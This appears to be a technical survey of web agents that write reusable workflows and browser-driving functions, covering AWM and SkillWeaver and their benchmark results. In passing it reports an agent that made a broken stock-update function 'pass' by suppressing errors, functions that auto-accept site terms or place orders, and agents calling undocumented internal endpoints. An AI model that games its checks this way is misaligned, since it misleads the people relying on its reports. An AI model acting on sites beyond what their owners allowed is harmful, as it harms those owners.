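# Web agents that write their own functions and skill libraries by exploring websites

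## Web agents and the four kinds of shortcut they write

A web agent is a language model that reads web pages and acts on them to complete a task, such as finding an old order or editing a product listing. Most web agents work through a page as a person would, one click or keystroke at a time. Since 2024, researchers have built agents that explore a site, work out how to do a common task there, and save the method as instructions or program code. The next time the task comes up, the agent can skip some or all of the clicking. A reusable method like this is called a skill, and the collection of skills an agent can use is its skill library.

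### The loop

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop that nearly all of these systems share. At each step, the agent picks an action based on the user's request, an observation of the current page, and a history of what it has seen and done. The browser carries out the action, the site moves to a new state, and the agent gets a new observation. The loop ends when the agent declares itself finished or hits a step limit.

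The observation is usually a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. The accessibility tree, which screen readers also use, is a simplified outline of the page that lists each element's role (such as button or link), text and properties. WebArena numbers the elements, so an agent presses "Add to Cart" by issuing `click [1582]`. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) draws numbered boxes on the screenshot for the same purpose. Its agent keeps all its past thoughts and actions but only the three most recent observations, because too many old pages can confuse the model.

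Primitive actions are the basic browser steps: click, hover, type, press a key, scroll, switch tabs, and go back. WebArena also includes `goto(URL)`, which opens an address directly, so an agent that jumps straight to a results page is using an action available to every agent on the benchmark.

The harness is the software that feeds observations to the model, executes its actions and handles retries, and it can change a score considerably. In *WebArena-Pro*, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in a plain browsing harness and in OpenCode, a harness made for coding agents. The model solved 30.3% of the tasks in the browsing harness and 48.0% in OpenCode. The two set-ups also gave the model audio and video in different ways, so the harness may not explain the whole gap.

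### Adding skills to the menu

The set of actions an agent may take at a step is its action space. Call the primitive ones A_prim. A library of callable skills enlarges the space to

A_prim ∪ A_skill

which is the formula that Prabhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *WALT*, give for their system, with "tools" where the formula here has "skill". The union sign means that the agent loses nothing. It can still click and scroll, and at any step it can instead call something like `search(query='blue kayak', category='Boats', sort_by='price')` as one action.

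The library can also grow while the agent works. In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), the agent adds each new skill that passes its tests to its action space. It induces a skill by turning one or more recorded attempts into a general procedure with parameters, so that a specific search term such as "blue kayak" becomes a parameter that accepts any query. The agent has no answer key while it learns, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model that drives the agent, judges which attempts succeeded and are worth learning from.

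Adding functions to an agent's menu of actions can help it finish more tasks just by saving steps, even if it gets no better at reading pages. Prabhu and colleagues count eight or more interface steps in a search for the cheapest blue kayak on a classifieds site. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), whose agent writes functions by exploring websites, allowed the agent ten steps per task on WebArena. Under that cap, a search that took eight steps would leave two for the rest of the task, while a single function call would leave nine. But a longer menu is harder to choose from. Zheng and colleagues added a separate module that picks out the relevant functions and drops any whose preconditions do not hold on the current page.

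The idea is older than language models. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the "option" to reinforcement learning. An option is a small policy with rules for where it may start and when it stops, and a learner can select it as if it were one action. Browser macro recorders such as Selenium IDE save a person's clicks and keystrokes as a script and replay them, but the person has to decide when the script applies. The closest predecessor is Voyager (2023), an agent that explored the game Minecraft. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists its parts as an automatic curriculum, a growing library of executable code, feedback from the game, and repeated repair. Voyager's language model both wrote the routines and chose among them, and web agents adopted that combination for use on sites that belong to other people.

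### One search, four shortcuts

A user's request for the cheapest blue kayak on a classifieds site can show what an agent may end up storing.

**Written instructions** are short recipes that the agent saves in words, such as "type {product-name} into the search box, press the search button, open the sort menu, choose lowest price". *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced routines of this form, with placeholders where the original task had a particular product. A store of such recipes is called a workflow memory. It doesn't change the agent's action space, because the recipe goes into the model's prompt and the agent carries it out itself. The recipe saves the agent wrong turns, but every page still loads, and the model still looks at each one and chooses each click. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) says the same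 of memory methods in general, since what they retrieve is input to a model "that still decides each step".

**Code that replays clicks.** Here the agent stores a program, a learned function, and calls it as a single action. One function from Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, `search_product`, clicks the search box, fills in the query and presses Enter. The browser opens the same pages as before and the site receives the same clicks, but the model no longer looks at the pages in between. For example, SkillWeaver wrote a function for Drugs.com that identifies a pill from its imprint, colour and shape. One of its lines clicks a link labelled "Agree and Continue", so the function accepts the site's terms on every run without any model reading them.

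**A parameterised URL** is an address that contains the details of a request, such as `/search?q=blue+kayak&category=boats&sort=price`. Many sites use them for search results. An agent that has spotted the pattern can fill in its own values and go straight to the results page, skipping the front page, the search form and the category and sort menus. The results page still loads in full, and the agent reads it as usual. Replacing a series of clicks with one such address is called URL promotion, and WALT tries it on every skill it builds. Prabhu and colleagues tell their tool-writing agent that this typically works for GET requests, which browsers send to fetch pages or data, and so for searching, filtering, sorting and paging through results. Posting an advert usually still requires filling in the form.

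**A direct call to an internal endpoint.** On many modern sites the results page arrives half empty, and a script in the page then requests the listings from the site's server as structured data. The address the script calls is an internal endpoint, which the site's own pages depend on but the owner has not published for outsiders. An agent that records the browser's traffic can find that address and call it without the page. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes a commercial system, Unbrowse, that does this; Tham works for the company that makes it. When a stored call works, no browser has to start and no model has to process the state of a page. The server still runs its own checks, so a request that needs a login must still include one. The agent loses anything that exists only on the visible page, including notices and layout. In the kayak example, if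 the seller never typed the word "blue", the colour is only in the photograph, and the agent would have to fetch the image separately to see it.

Skills often combine these kinds of shortcut. A single WALT tool can open a promoted URL, click through a form, extract some text, and pass one awkward step back to a language model.

### Two meanings of "API"

Papers on the subject use "API" (application programming interface) to mean two different things, and readers who miss this will misread the results.

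In *SkillWeaver*, Zheng and colleagues explicitly use "API" to mean a Python function containing code for Playwright, a library that drives a browser. Calling the function makes a browser click and type. In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) use the term for an HTTP interface on a server, which lets the agent send a request and get data back without using a web page. In their example, a browsing agent was asked how many commits one user had made to a software project. It logged in, opened the project's commits, scrolled until it reached its limit of fifteen steps, and wrongly concluded that the user had made none. The agent with access to the server's interface needed three lines of code. Zheng and colleagues also use "API" in this second sense when they compare their browser-driving functions with "human-crafted APIs" that follow the HTTP pattern.

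A function that clicks a button stops working when a redesign moves or renames the button. Such a redesign doesn't affect an HTTP call, which breaks instead when the server changes the fields it requires or returns.

The HTTP sense covers both documented APIs, which site owners publish for outside use, and internal endpoints. Song and colleagues used official documentation where a site had any. Where it was lacking, they extracted undocumented calls from the site's source code and had a language model write the documentation. They could do this because the sites were research copies with open code. An agent on a stranger's live site has to work from the traffic alone, without being told which calls the owner allows.

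### What the benchmarks look at

Most of the figures in this literature come from four benchmarks. They differ in what they inspect before they count a task as done.

WebArena has 812 tasks, written from 241 templates. Its sites are working copies that researchers host themselves, including a shop, the shop's management system, a discussion forum, a GitLab code host and a map. A checker program scores each attempt. For a question, it compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, either by matching text or by asking a language model whether the two mean the same. For a task that changes something, it queries the site's database or inspects the page where the change should appear. For a task that asks for a page, it compares the address the agent reached with the correct one. The checker mostly ignores the route, because Zhou and colleagues wanted it to accept any valid path to a goal.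 In 2023 their best GPT-4 agent solved 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people.

A later release, WebArena-Verified, keeps the tasks and tightens the scoring. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes its tasks and reference answers as audited and its evaluators as deterministic. According to *Web$hell* (2026), the WebArena-Verified checker uses the agent's recorded interactions as well as its final response, so it has at least some information about how the agent reached its answer.

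*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) adds 910 tasks that require looking at pictures, on three self-hosted sites for classifieds, shopping and forum posts. Its checker evaluates answers and final pages much as WebArena's does, and it can also examine images. In one task, the agent must find something like what a man in a photo is wearing and add it to a wish list. The checker opens the wish list and uses a vision model to determine whether the item is a polo shirt and whether it is green.

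The other two benchmarks use live websites, whose databases outsiders can't query. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 sites. Its automatic checker is a language model that sees the task, the agent's answer and the last few screenshots, and it agreed with human graders 85.3% of the time. By early 2025, the reported success rates of some agents on WebVoyager were near 90%. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) cast doubt on what those rates meant by testing a crude agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there, without using the site any further. This agent solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

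Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 sites, and the same crude agent solved 22% of a sample from it. Its automatic checker, WebJudge, lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and uses them and the record of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. It leaves out the agent's closing message, which Xue and colleagues found tends to contain made-up claims. WebJudge agrees with human graders about 85% of the time. WALT later used the same design to let an agent check its own work, so judges used in learning and checkers used in scoring are not always clearly distinct.

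### When is a shortcut legitimate?

People who build tests for web agents disagree on whether the route is part of the task. Xue and colleagues started each agent on the right site and told it not to use Google Search, because they wanted to measure navigation and a search engine would have let the agent avoid it. WebArena accepted any route that reached the goal. The 300 newer tasks from Kerboua and colleagues, on which the best agents reach 62.3%, fall in between. Their scoring can require that the agent viewed a certain page as well as that the right file exists at the end.

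Structured calls can be more accountable than clicks. Zhu and Cai point out that a service can more easily identify the caller, check the arguments and log the request when an operation arrives as a structured call than when it arrives as clicks on a screen. They recommend that agents prefer such calls where the meaning and the authorisation are adequate. An owner who documents an API has at least offered it for use, but when an agent calls an internal endpoint it found behind a web page, the owner has offered only the page.

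An agent that finds the cheapest blue kayak without opening the search page may have learned how the site works, or it may have bypassed an interface that the test's author, the user or the site's owner expected it to use. It is unclear which of these is the right description and who gets to decide.

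## Routines stored as written instructions

The simplest kind of skill is a set of written instructions that the agent reads before it acts. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) stores skills this way. Wang, Mao and colleagues released it in September 2024 and published it in 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Several later systems use it as a baseline.

### How an attempt becomes a workflow

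AWM starts from recorded attempts, each consisting of a user's request and the steps taken to fulfil it. Each step pairs an observation of the page with an action. AWM learns only from attempts that a person annotated as correct examples or that a judge approved as successful.

A language model then reads the successful attempts and looks for recurring sequences of actions. It is prompted to write non-overlapping routines of at least two steps, with descriptive names in place of anything that changes from task to task. The routines are meant to be smaller than whole tasks. For example, few users will ask an agent to buy dry cat food on Amazon and have it delivered to their address, but many requests involve searching Amazon for a product. So the model writes a routine for the search alone and replaces "dry cat food" with the placeholder `{product-name}`.

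A finished workflow has a short description of its goal and a list of steps. Each step describes what the page shows, then gives the reason for the next action and the action itself, such as `click('order-link-id')`.

Wang, Mao and colleagues write the ordinary agent as

L(q, M, o) → a

where L is the language model, q the request, M the text in its memory, o the current observation and a the action it chooses. M begins as documentation for the basic actions. AWM adds a set of workflows, W:

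L(q, M + W, o) → a

Nothing else changes. AWM keeps a separate collection for each website, which limits the added text to about seven workflows.

### Learning beforehand or during the test

In the offline version, the model reads all the annotated examples for a website in one prompt and writes the workflows once. The agent then uses the same set for every test task. This works best when the examples resemble the tasks. They differed on Amazon, where the training examples covered buying things but the test was about applying for jobs. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) argues that learning in advance is worth the tokens if the agent keeps returning to a stable site, but not if it visits rarely or the site changes in the meantime.

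The online version needs no annotated examples. The agent attempts the first test query with no workflows, and a judge decides whether it succeeded. If the judge accepts the attempt, the model turns it into one or more workflows and adds them to the prompt before the next query. Judging attempts and writing workflows together add about 10.8% to the tokens the agent uses to act. The agent also learns from the test queries themselves, which makes its score harder to interpret.

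WebArena's map site shows how the collection grows. Early on, the agent gets a request to show a place on the map. It types the name into the search box and presses the search button, and AWM saves this as "find a place by its name":

`fill('145', {location})`
`click('147')`

A later request asks for a place's zip code. The agent follows the same two steps, finds the code in the search results and reports it. AWM then saves a longer workflow, "get the zip code of a place", which has the two lines above and a third:

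`send_msg_to_user("The zip code is {zip-code}")`

The longer workflow copies the steps of the shorter one rather than calling it, as one program might call another, so a change to the search page would leave both out of date. The collection for the map site also came to include workflows for working out driving times and deciding whether a drive fits into a given time. After about 40 map tasks, the agent was 22.5 points ahead of the same agent without workflows.

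The numbers 145 and 147 are labels for elements on the page. Some published workflows use descriptive names for these too, but others keep the raw number, such as `click('42')` for a link to the forums. A number from an old page may match no element on a new page, or the wrong one, so the agent still has to find the right element on the current page at every step.

### Results on WebArena

WebArena has no training examples, so Wang, Mao and colleagues ran only the online version there. It solved 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.5% for BrowserGym, which had been the best published agent without site-specific help from people. The 51.1% gain in their abstract is this 12-point difference relative to BrowserGym's score.

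BrowserGym's agent read each page's HTML and its accessibility tree, while AWM's agent read only the tree. When BrowserGym's agent was also given only the tree, it scored 15.0%, which would make AWM's gain more than 20 points. But that overall score is hard to reconcile with the same agent's scores on the five individual sites, which average 19.3%. Averaged over the sites, AWM's gain is about 18 points. The model used is also unclear, because the 2024 version lists GPT-4 and the ICML version lists GPT-4o, with identical scores.

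SteP is a stronger comparison. It uses 14 workflows that human experts wrote specifically for WebArena, and it solved 33.0% of tasks. AWM did better than SteP on the map and the shop's management system but worse on the shop and the forum, so its automatically written workflows were roughly as useful as the experts'.

Workflows also shortened the average attempt from 7.9 steps to 5.9. Each remaining step still cost about 5,700 tokens.

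Many WebArena tasks share a template, and an agent that has solved one has a nearly complete recipe for the others, which could inflate AWM's score. To check for this, Wang, Mao and colleagues picked one task at random from each template, leaving 197 tasks. AWM solved 33.2% of these, and BrowserGym's tree-only agent solved 20.5%. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on near-duplicates, although with so few tasks either score could be off by about six points. The tasks still share the same five sites, so the test is evidence that workflows carry over to different tasks on a familiar site.

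### Results on Mind2Web

The evidence for unfamiliar sites comes from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites. The agent sees a saved page and the correct steps so far, then predicts the next action (*Mind2Web*, 2023). A step succeeds if the agent picks the right element and performs the right action on it. A task succeeds only if every step does. The pages don't respond to the agent, and a different route that would have worked on the live site can count as a failure.

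The 24.6% relative gain in AWM's abstract is in the success rate for single steps, although the conclusion calls it task success. With GPT-4 and offline workflows, step success on familiar sites rose from 36.2% to 45.1%, and whole-task success rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The baselines match those in *Mind2Web*, where GPT-4 ran on only 50 tasks per test because of its cost, so 2.0% is one completed task.

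| Mind2Web test | Measure | GPT-4 baseline | Offline AWM | Online AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks on familiar sites | Steps | 36.2% | 45.1% | 43.6% |
| | Whole tasks | 2.0% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| New sites in familiar domains | Steps | 30.1% | 33.7% | 33.9% |
| | Whole tasks | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| New domains | Steps | 26.4% | 32.6% | 35.5% |
| | Whole tasks | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The 2024 version gives the baseline's step success on new domains as 18.6%, but in *Mind2Web* that is the score of the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored 26.4%. The ICML version has the right number in its main table, but its text still gives a gain of 14.0 to 16.9 points. Measured against GPT-4's score, the gain is 6.2 to 9.1 points.

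This matters because the abstract says that AWM's advantage over the baselines grows as the test moves further from the training examples. But with the right baseline, the gain is smallest on new sites in familiar domains and about as large in new domains as on familiar sites. The online version does improve relative to the offline one, from 1.5 points behind on familiar sites to 2.9 points ahead in new domains, as one would expect since it learns on the test sites themselves.

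In the new domains, the offline agent received workflows picked at random from the training domains, and even these raised step success by 6.2 points. Some of the benefit may come from seeing any worked examples, or from differences in prompt layout, rather than from knowledge of the site. On unfamiliar sites, neither version completed clearly more whole tasks than the baseline.

### How much the placeholders help

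Wang, Mao and colleagues also tried a version with almost no abstraction. Simple rules remove duplicate attempts and invalid actions, and the remaining attempts go into the prompt whole, with their original values. On WebArena, this version solved 35.6% of the tasks, compared with 35.5% for the workflows with placeholders, though it took slightly more steps (6.3 compared with 5.9). Nearly all of the gain on WebArena therefore seems to come from having successful attempts from the same site in the prompt.

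Placeholders helped more on Mind2Web, where step success was 45.1% with them and 43.4% without. Wang, Mao and colleagues suggest that complete examples bias the agent towards elements like those in the example, even when the new task needs different ones.

The wording of the recipes mattered little. Replacing code-like actions with sentences such as "click the submit button" raised step success from 45.1% to 45.4%. Adding the page's HTML to each step made results slightly worse in a test with GPT-3.5, perhaps because the excerpts were long and often left out the element the agent needed.

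### Offering workflows as single actions

The steps in a workflow are already close to code, so Wang, Mao and colleagues tried turning each workflow into a function that the agent could call, such as `login(username, password)`. On Mind2Web's familiar sites, step success rose from 45.1% to 46.4%. Whole-task success fell from 4.8% to 3.6% in their table, but they write in the text that it stayed at 3.2%. Neither version shows a large benefit, and the agent called the new functions in only 18.5% of the tasks.

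Flight booking is one example of what can go wrong with a function whose steps are fixed. When a user types "New York" as a destination, many sites show a list of nearby airports. The function has to specify an airport before the list appears. The written workflow instead includes a step to click `{best-popup-option}`, which the agent fills in after reading the list.

With workflows in the prompt, GPT-4 chose the right element more often on Mind2Web, but its score for choosing what to do with the element fell from 60.6 to 57.3. Wang, Mao and colleagues think that agents sometimes follow a workflow when the page requires a different action, even though they are free to depart from it.

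### Smaller gains with newer models

AWM's original results come from models that are now old. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reran AWM on WebArena with three newer models, leaving out the map site because of technical problems.

| Model | No memory | AWM |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% |

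Claude also took more steps with the workflows than without them (8.9 versus 8.0). On Mind2Web, the two Gemini models gained at most 0.7 points in step success, and both did slightly worse in new domains.

These runs probably understate AWM somewhat, since they omit one of its best sites and come from a paper that proposes a competitor. That competitor, ReasoningBank, is also a text memory, but it stores general strategies and warnings drawn from both failures and successes. It raised the three scores in the table to 48.8%, 53.9% and 46.3%, so written memory can evidently still help these models, even if click-by-click routines mostly don't. My best guess is that the routines add little because newer models already know how to search an online shop.

 

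*Exploring the Pre-conditions for Memory-Learning Agents* applied AWM to weaker, open-weight Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models and found minimal gains when the models wrote their own workflows. When the same models used workflows written by a strong GPT model, their success rates rose by 64–87% in relative terms. Writing a good workflow seems to take a more capable model than following one.

### No way to run a recipe

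AWM checks the attempt that a workflow comes from, but not the workflow itself. That check is also unreliable. Ouyang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgements on WebArena's shopping site were correct 72.7% of the time. When they gave AWM failed attempts to learn from as well as successful ones, its score on that site fell from 44.4% to 42.2%.

An agent can also learn a bad rule from an attempt that really succeeded. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to edit the first row after filtering a table, and so edits the wrong record when the table is sorted differently. The paper's system has a model score each attempt on four criteria, including whether the lesson will generalise, and holds back memories with low scores. This should catch some bad rules, but the scores still depend on one model's judgement of a text.

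*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* notes that a text memory contains nothing a computer can execute on its own. An agent therefore has no direct way to test a written routine before relying on it, whereas it can run code first. On the shopping site, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues measured 39.0% success with verified text skills and 32.6% with unverified ones.

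## Functions written by exploring a website

SkillWeaver, which Zheng and colleagues released in April 2025, stores its skills as code. Unlike AWM, it can learn without annotated examples or user requests. Its agent starts with only a website and has to work out what is worth learning there.

The agent uses GPT-4o and spends 160 iterations on each site. In each iteration, it either attempts a skill it has just proposed or tests one it wrote earlier. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 400 functions for the five WebArena sites, or about 88 per site.

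### Choosing what to practise

As in Voyager, a language model sets the tasks. It gets a screenshot of the current page, the page's address and accessibility tree, and a list of the skills it has already proposed. It returns a short description of a new skill, such as "Identify pill using pill identifier".

The tasks can be procedural, navigational or information-seeking. A procedural task takes several actions, such as entering a pill's features in a form and submitting it. A navigational task leads to a particular part of a site, such as the customer reviews in a shop's management system. An information-seeking task collects data that an agent would otherwise have to page through, such as every commit in a code repository.

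Zheng and colleagues wanted short, reusable skills, but their scoring rule favours long ones. The model rates the usefulness of each proposed skill from 1 to 5, estimates how many clicks and typing actions it takes, adds the two numbers and picks the skill with the highest total. It would therefore pick a rarely needed skill with ten actions (1 + 10 = 11) over a very useful one with three (5 + 3 = 8).

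SkillWeaver's library ended up with many long functions. Lou and colleagues found a larger share of complex, task-specific functions in it than in WALT or in a collection of human-written APIs, and agents never called many of them on WebArena. They blame the attempt to pack whole trajectories into single functions, though the scoring rule may also have contributed.

On live sites, the prompt also steers the model away from actions with side effects, such as creating accounts or contacting people. This may not always have worked. On Cars.com, the agent wrote a function that fills in a name and email address and asks for price quotes on up to five cars. Its usage log records that it "requested quotes for multiple listings", so either the agent contacted car dealers while exploring or the log is wrong.

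### Practising and judging

For a procedural or navigational task, the agent works in the browser. At each step it writes a short piece of Python that can perform several clicks and keystrokes on the same page and call functions from earlier iterations. The record of the attempt contains the pages, the agent's reasoning, its code and any errors.

A judge gets the task, this record and a screenshot of the final page, and decides whether the attempt succeeded. Only attempts that it accepts become functions. The judge can't inspect the site's database, so it could accept a change that looks complete on the screen but never took effect. The agent may also retry a task until the judge accepts an attempt. If the agent can't do the task, every retry is another chance for the judge to accept a failure by mistake.

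For information-seeking tasks, a model writes the extraction code without a practice run, using the HTML of the page where the previous task ended. A model then compares the extracted data with the page and suggests corrections if they don't match. Long pages are truncated in the prompt, so the model may write code for a list whose end was cut off.

### Writing the function

Next, a model turns the record of a successful attempt into a Python function. In the code that Zheng and colleagues released, the model works from one attempt at a time, so it has to guess which values will change from task to task.

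The prompt sets rules to make functions reusable. A function should begin by opening the page where its work starts, so that the agent can call it from anywhere on the site. It should take arguments that a person would know, such as `item_name` rather than `item_id`. It should find buttons and fields by their role and visible name in the accessibility tree, although Zheng and colleagues note that some sites don't translate well into this format.

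Each function also has a written description, which includes a log of how past runs went. When the agent later works on a task, its prompt contains the function's name, parameters and description but not the body of the code. A wrong description can therefore mislead the agent even when the code is right.

A program checks each new function for common mistakes and sends any it finds back to the model. The released code allows up to ten rewrites. These checks can catch a syntax error or a missing description, but not a function that presses the wrong button.

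### The pill identifier

The function for Drugs.com shows what comes out. In shortened form, with comments added, it looks like this:

```
async def identify_pill(page, imprint, color=None, shape=None):
    # 1. open the site's pill identifier (line omitted)

    # 2. accept the terms
    await page.get_by_role("link", name="Agree and Continue").click()

    # 3. enter the imprint, colour and shape (lines omitted)

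    # 4. find the search button
    search_button = page.locator("button.ddc-btn.ddc-btn-block[data-submit-loading]")

    # 5. press it
    await search_button.click()
```

The parameter `page` is the browser page that the code controls. The imprint is the text stamped on the pill, and the agent must supply it. Colour and shape are optional.

The usage log records a run with the imprint "93 5510", the colour white and the shape oval. It also records that the function originally looked for a button named "Search", but more than one element matched, which causes an error in Playwright. The model fixed this by finding the button through its CSS classes, which are labels used mainly for styling.

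This repair breaks the rule about using roles and visible names. The function would fail if a redesign changed `ddc-btn-block`, even if the button's name and appearance stayed the same.

The function ends when it presses the search button. It doesn't return the name of a pill, so the agent still has to read the results page. The log shows that the search went through, but not whether it found the right pill.

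### Running and debugging new functions

In the last stage, the agent runs the function. If the function needs arguments other than the browser page, a model makes them up. If the run produces an error, the agent can look at the page, finish the task another way and correct the function.

Zheng and colleagues describe a function that was supposed to delete a GitLab project's merged branches. GitLab requires the user to confirm by typing "delete" into a text box. The function looked for a text box and found two, because the site's search box was on the same page, so Playwright raised an error. The agent looked at the page, found the text box inside the confirmation dialog, typed the word and completed the deletion. It then changed the function to look only inside the dialog. An error message that identifies a specific line makes this sort of repair much easier.

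However, a function only had to run without an error to count as "verified", a weaker standard than some other systems use. Zheng and colleagues found that this let broken functions through. One was supposed to change a product's stock level in the shop's management system, but it had failed because it couldn't find the elements it needed on the page. The model made the function check for each element and print a message if it was missing, instead of fixing the cause. The function could then run without an error and leave the stock level unchanged.

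In a later benchmark, *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) ran SkillWeaver with DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on self-hosted copies of GitLab, the Magento shop system and WordPress. On the versions of the sites where the agent had learned its functions, none of its function calls failed, but it completed only 35.1% of the tasks. The agent called about one function per task, so many of the task failures probably happened outside those calls.

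Made-up arguments also cause problems. Zheng and colleagues list `apply_discount_code` among their correctly implemented functions, but the only run in its log used the code "DISCOUNT10", which the shop rejected. The function just fills in the box and presses the button, although it is described as also checking for error messages after an invalid discount code. In another case, the agent couldn't verify a function for adding a collaborator to a GitLab project because it had no suitable email addresses to try.

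Some functions can't run successfully without changing something. The log for `express_checkout` records a successful test that placed order number 000000191. The order was harmless in WebArena's copy of a shop, but a real shop would have sent the goods.

### Functions that call other functions

After enough iterations, the agent began to write functions that called its earlier ones. For example, `apply_multiple_filters` on Cars.com calls one function to close any pop-up covering the page, another to filter by make and model, and a third to set the distance and zip code. It then sets the maximum price itself and presses the search button.

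These functions can call one another, so a fix to the one that closes pop-ups helps every function that calls it, whereas AWM's workflows each copy the steps they share. A mistake in a shared function also affects every function that calls it, and can be hard to notice. For example, if `apply_multiple_filters` can't find the price menu, it prints a message and searches anyway. The agent gets no error, and its list of results includes cars over the user's budget.

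### Results on WebArena

Zheng and colleagues tested an agent with and without its functions on WebArena's 764 single-site tasks. The prompt required the agent to use a matching function if there was one. GPT-4o-mini used the functions GPT-4o had written.

| WebArena site | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with functions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 17.8% | 22.2% | 6.1% | 8.9% |
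| Map | 27.5% | 33.9% | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| Shop | 19.8% | 27.2% | 11.8% | 17.1% |
| Shop management | 18.7% | 25.8% | 3.3% | 7.7% |
| Forum | 37.7% | 50.0% | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| All tasks | 22.6% | 29.8% | 9.2% | 14.1% |

Overall, GPT-4o completed about 55 more of the 764 tasks (up from 173 to 228), and GPT-4o-mini completed about 38 more (up from 70 to 108). Gains this large are unlikely to be luck, and both models improved on every site. The numbers for single sites are small, though. On GitLab, GPT-4o gained eight tasks out of 180.

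The relative gains in the paper are less dependable than these figures. The gain for GPT-4o on WebArena is 31.8% in the abstract but 39.8% (the figure for live websites) in the results section. For GPT-4o-mini, it is 54.3% in the text but 45% in the table. The task counts match 31.8% and 54.3%.

Part of the benefit may come from functions saving steps, since each task is limited to ten. The agent without functions can already put several clicks on the same page into one step, so a function saves the most steps when a procedure crosses several pages, as a checkout does.

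SkillWeaver scored 29.8%, below the 33.0% of SteP, which uses workflows written by experts. SkillWeaver did better than SteP on the map and shop management sites and worse on the other three. SkillWeaver also scored below AWM's 35.5%, but AWM used a different agent and learned from the test queries as it ran. These totals don't show whether code is a better way to store skills than text.

### Giving a stronger model's functions to a weaker one

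Zheng and colleagues conclude that weaker agents benefit most from functions written by a stronger model. GPT-4o-mini did have the larger relative gain, because its initial score was so low, but GPT-4o gained more in percentage points (7.2 compared with 4.9). Even with the functions, GPT-4o-mini solved far fewer tasks than GPT-4o did without them.

Zheng and colleagues used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini. Lou and colleagues have since rerun SkillWeaver with newer models, and GPT-5 did slightly worse with functions written by GPT-4o than without them.

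Lou and colleagues also varied the model that wrote the functions, using the shop's management site. GPT-5-nano, a small model, solved 9.9% of the tasks there without functions, 12.1% with functions written by GPT-4o, 16.5% with those by GPT-5-mini and 17.6% with those by GPT-5. They describe this as a one-way transfer of ability, in which functions help reliably only when the model using them is clearly weaker than the one that wrote them.

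This could be good for a company that runs a cheap model on the same few sites every day, since it could use a strong model to explore each site once and write functions for the cheap model to reuse. It is less encouraging for the idea of an agent that keeps improving by learning from itself, because the same model would have to write and use the functions. GPT-4o did improve with its own functions, but in the newer tests GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 gained only a few points from theirs.

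### Results on live websites

The live test used tasks from Online-Mind2Web. To limit the cost of exploration, Zheng and colleagues kept only sites that had at least eight tasks and that Playwright could access, which left four sites and 57 tasks in total. They graded the attempts by hand and checked that every action was safe before it ran.

| Live site | Tasks | Without functions | With functions |
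|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs.com | 23 | 65.0% | 87.0% |
| Flights | 17 | 11.7% | 29.4% |
| Cookpad (recipes) | 8 | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Cars.com | 9 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| All tasks | 57 | 40.2% | 56.2% |

The overall gain of 16 points is nine more tasks, from 23 to 32. Five of the nine were on Drugs.com. With so few tasks, luck could explain much of the difference, so the evidence is weaker than on WebArena even though the gain looks larger.

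Three of the 23 tasks on Drugs.com involve identifying or searching for a pill by features such as its imprint, colour or shape, which is what `identify_pill` is for. The agent wrote its functions without being given the test tasks, so exploration can evidently find some of what people will ask for on a site with a few obvious uses.

In four of the nine Cars.com tasks, functions brought the agent to the page it needed, but the agent then failed at final steps that required understanding the page and reasoning about images. One task on the site is to find the cheapest hatchback in Madison with a red interior, heated seats and a premium sound system. A function can set the search filters, but the agent may still have to compare the cars itself.

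### Comparison with human-written APIs

Zheng and colleagues also gave the agent human-written HTTP APIs in place of its own browser-driving functions. The agent did about equally well with either on the forum and the shop, where the official APIs offer low and medium support. It did worse with its own functions on GitLab and the map, which have extensive APIs.

A function that drives a browser can only do what a site's pages allow. Exploration is therefore most useful on sites that offer little for programs to use directly.

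Human-written APIs also help a wider range of models. In tests by Lou and colleagues, they raised the WebArena scores of all five models, including GPT-5. GPT-5-nano's score rose from 10.1% to 22.5% with these APIs, and from 11.0% to 13.1% with SkillWeaver's functions. The two systems use different harnesses and the API collection is much larger, but the difference in gains is big enough that the functions' quality and coverage probably matter.

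### Wrong functions and wrong arguments

A working function is useful only if the agent calls it at the right time with the right arguments. Zheng and colleagues describe one failure of each kind on Cookpad.

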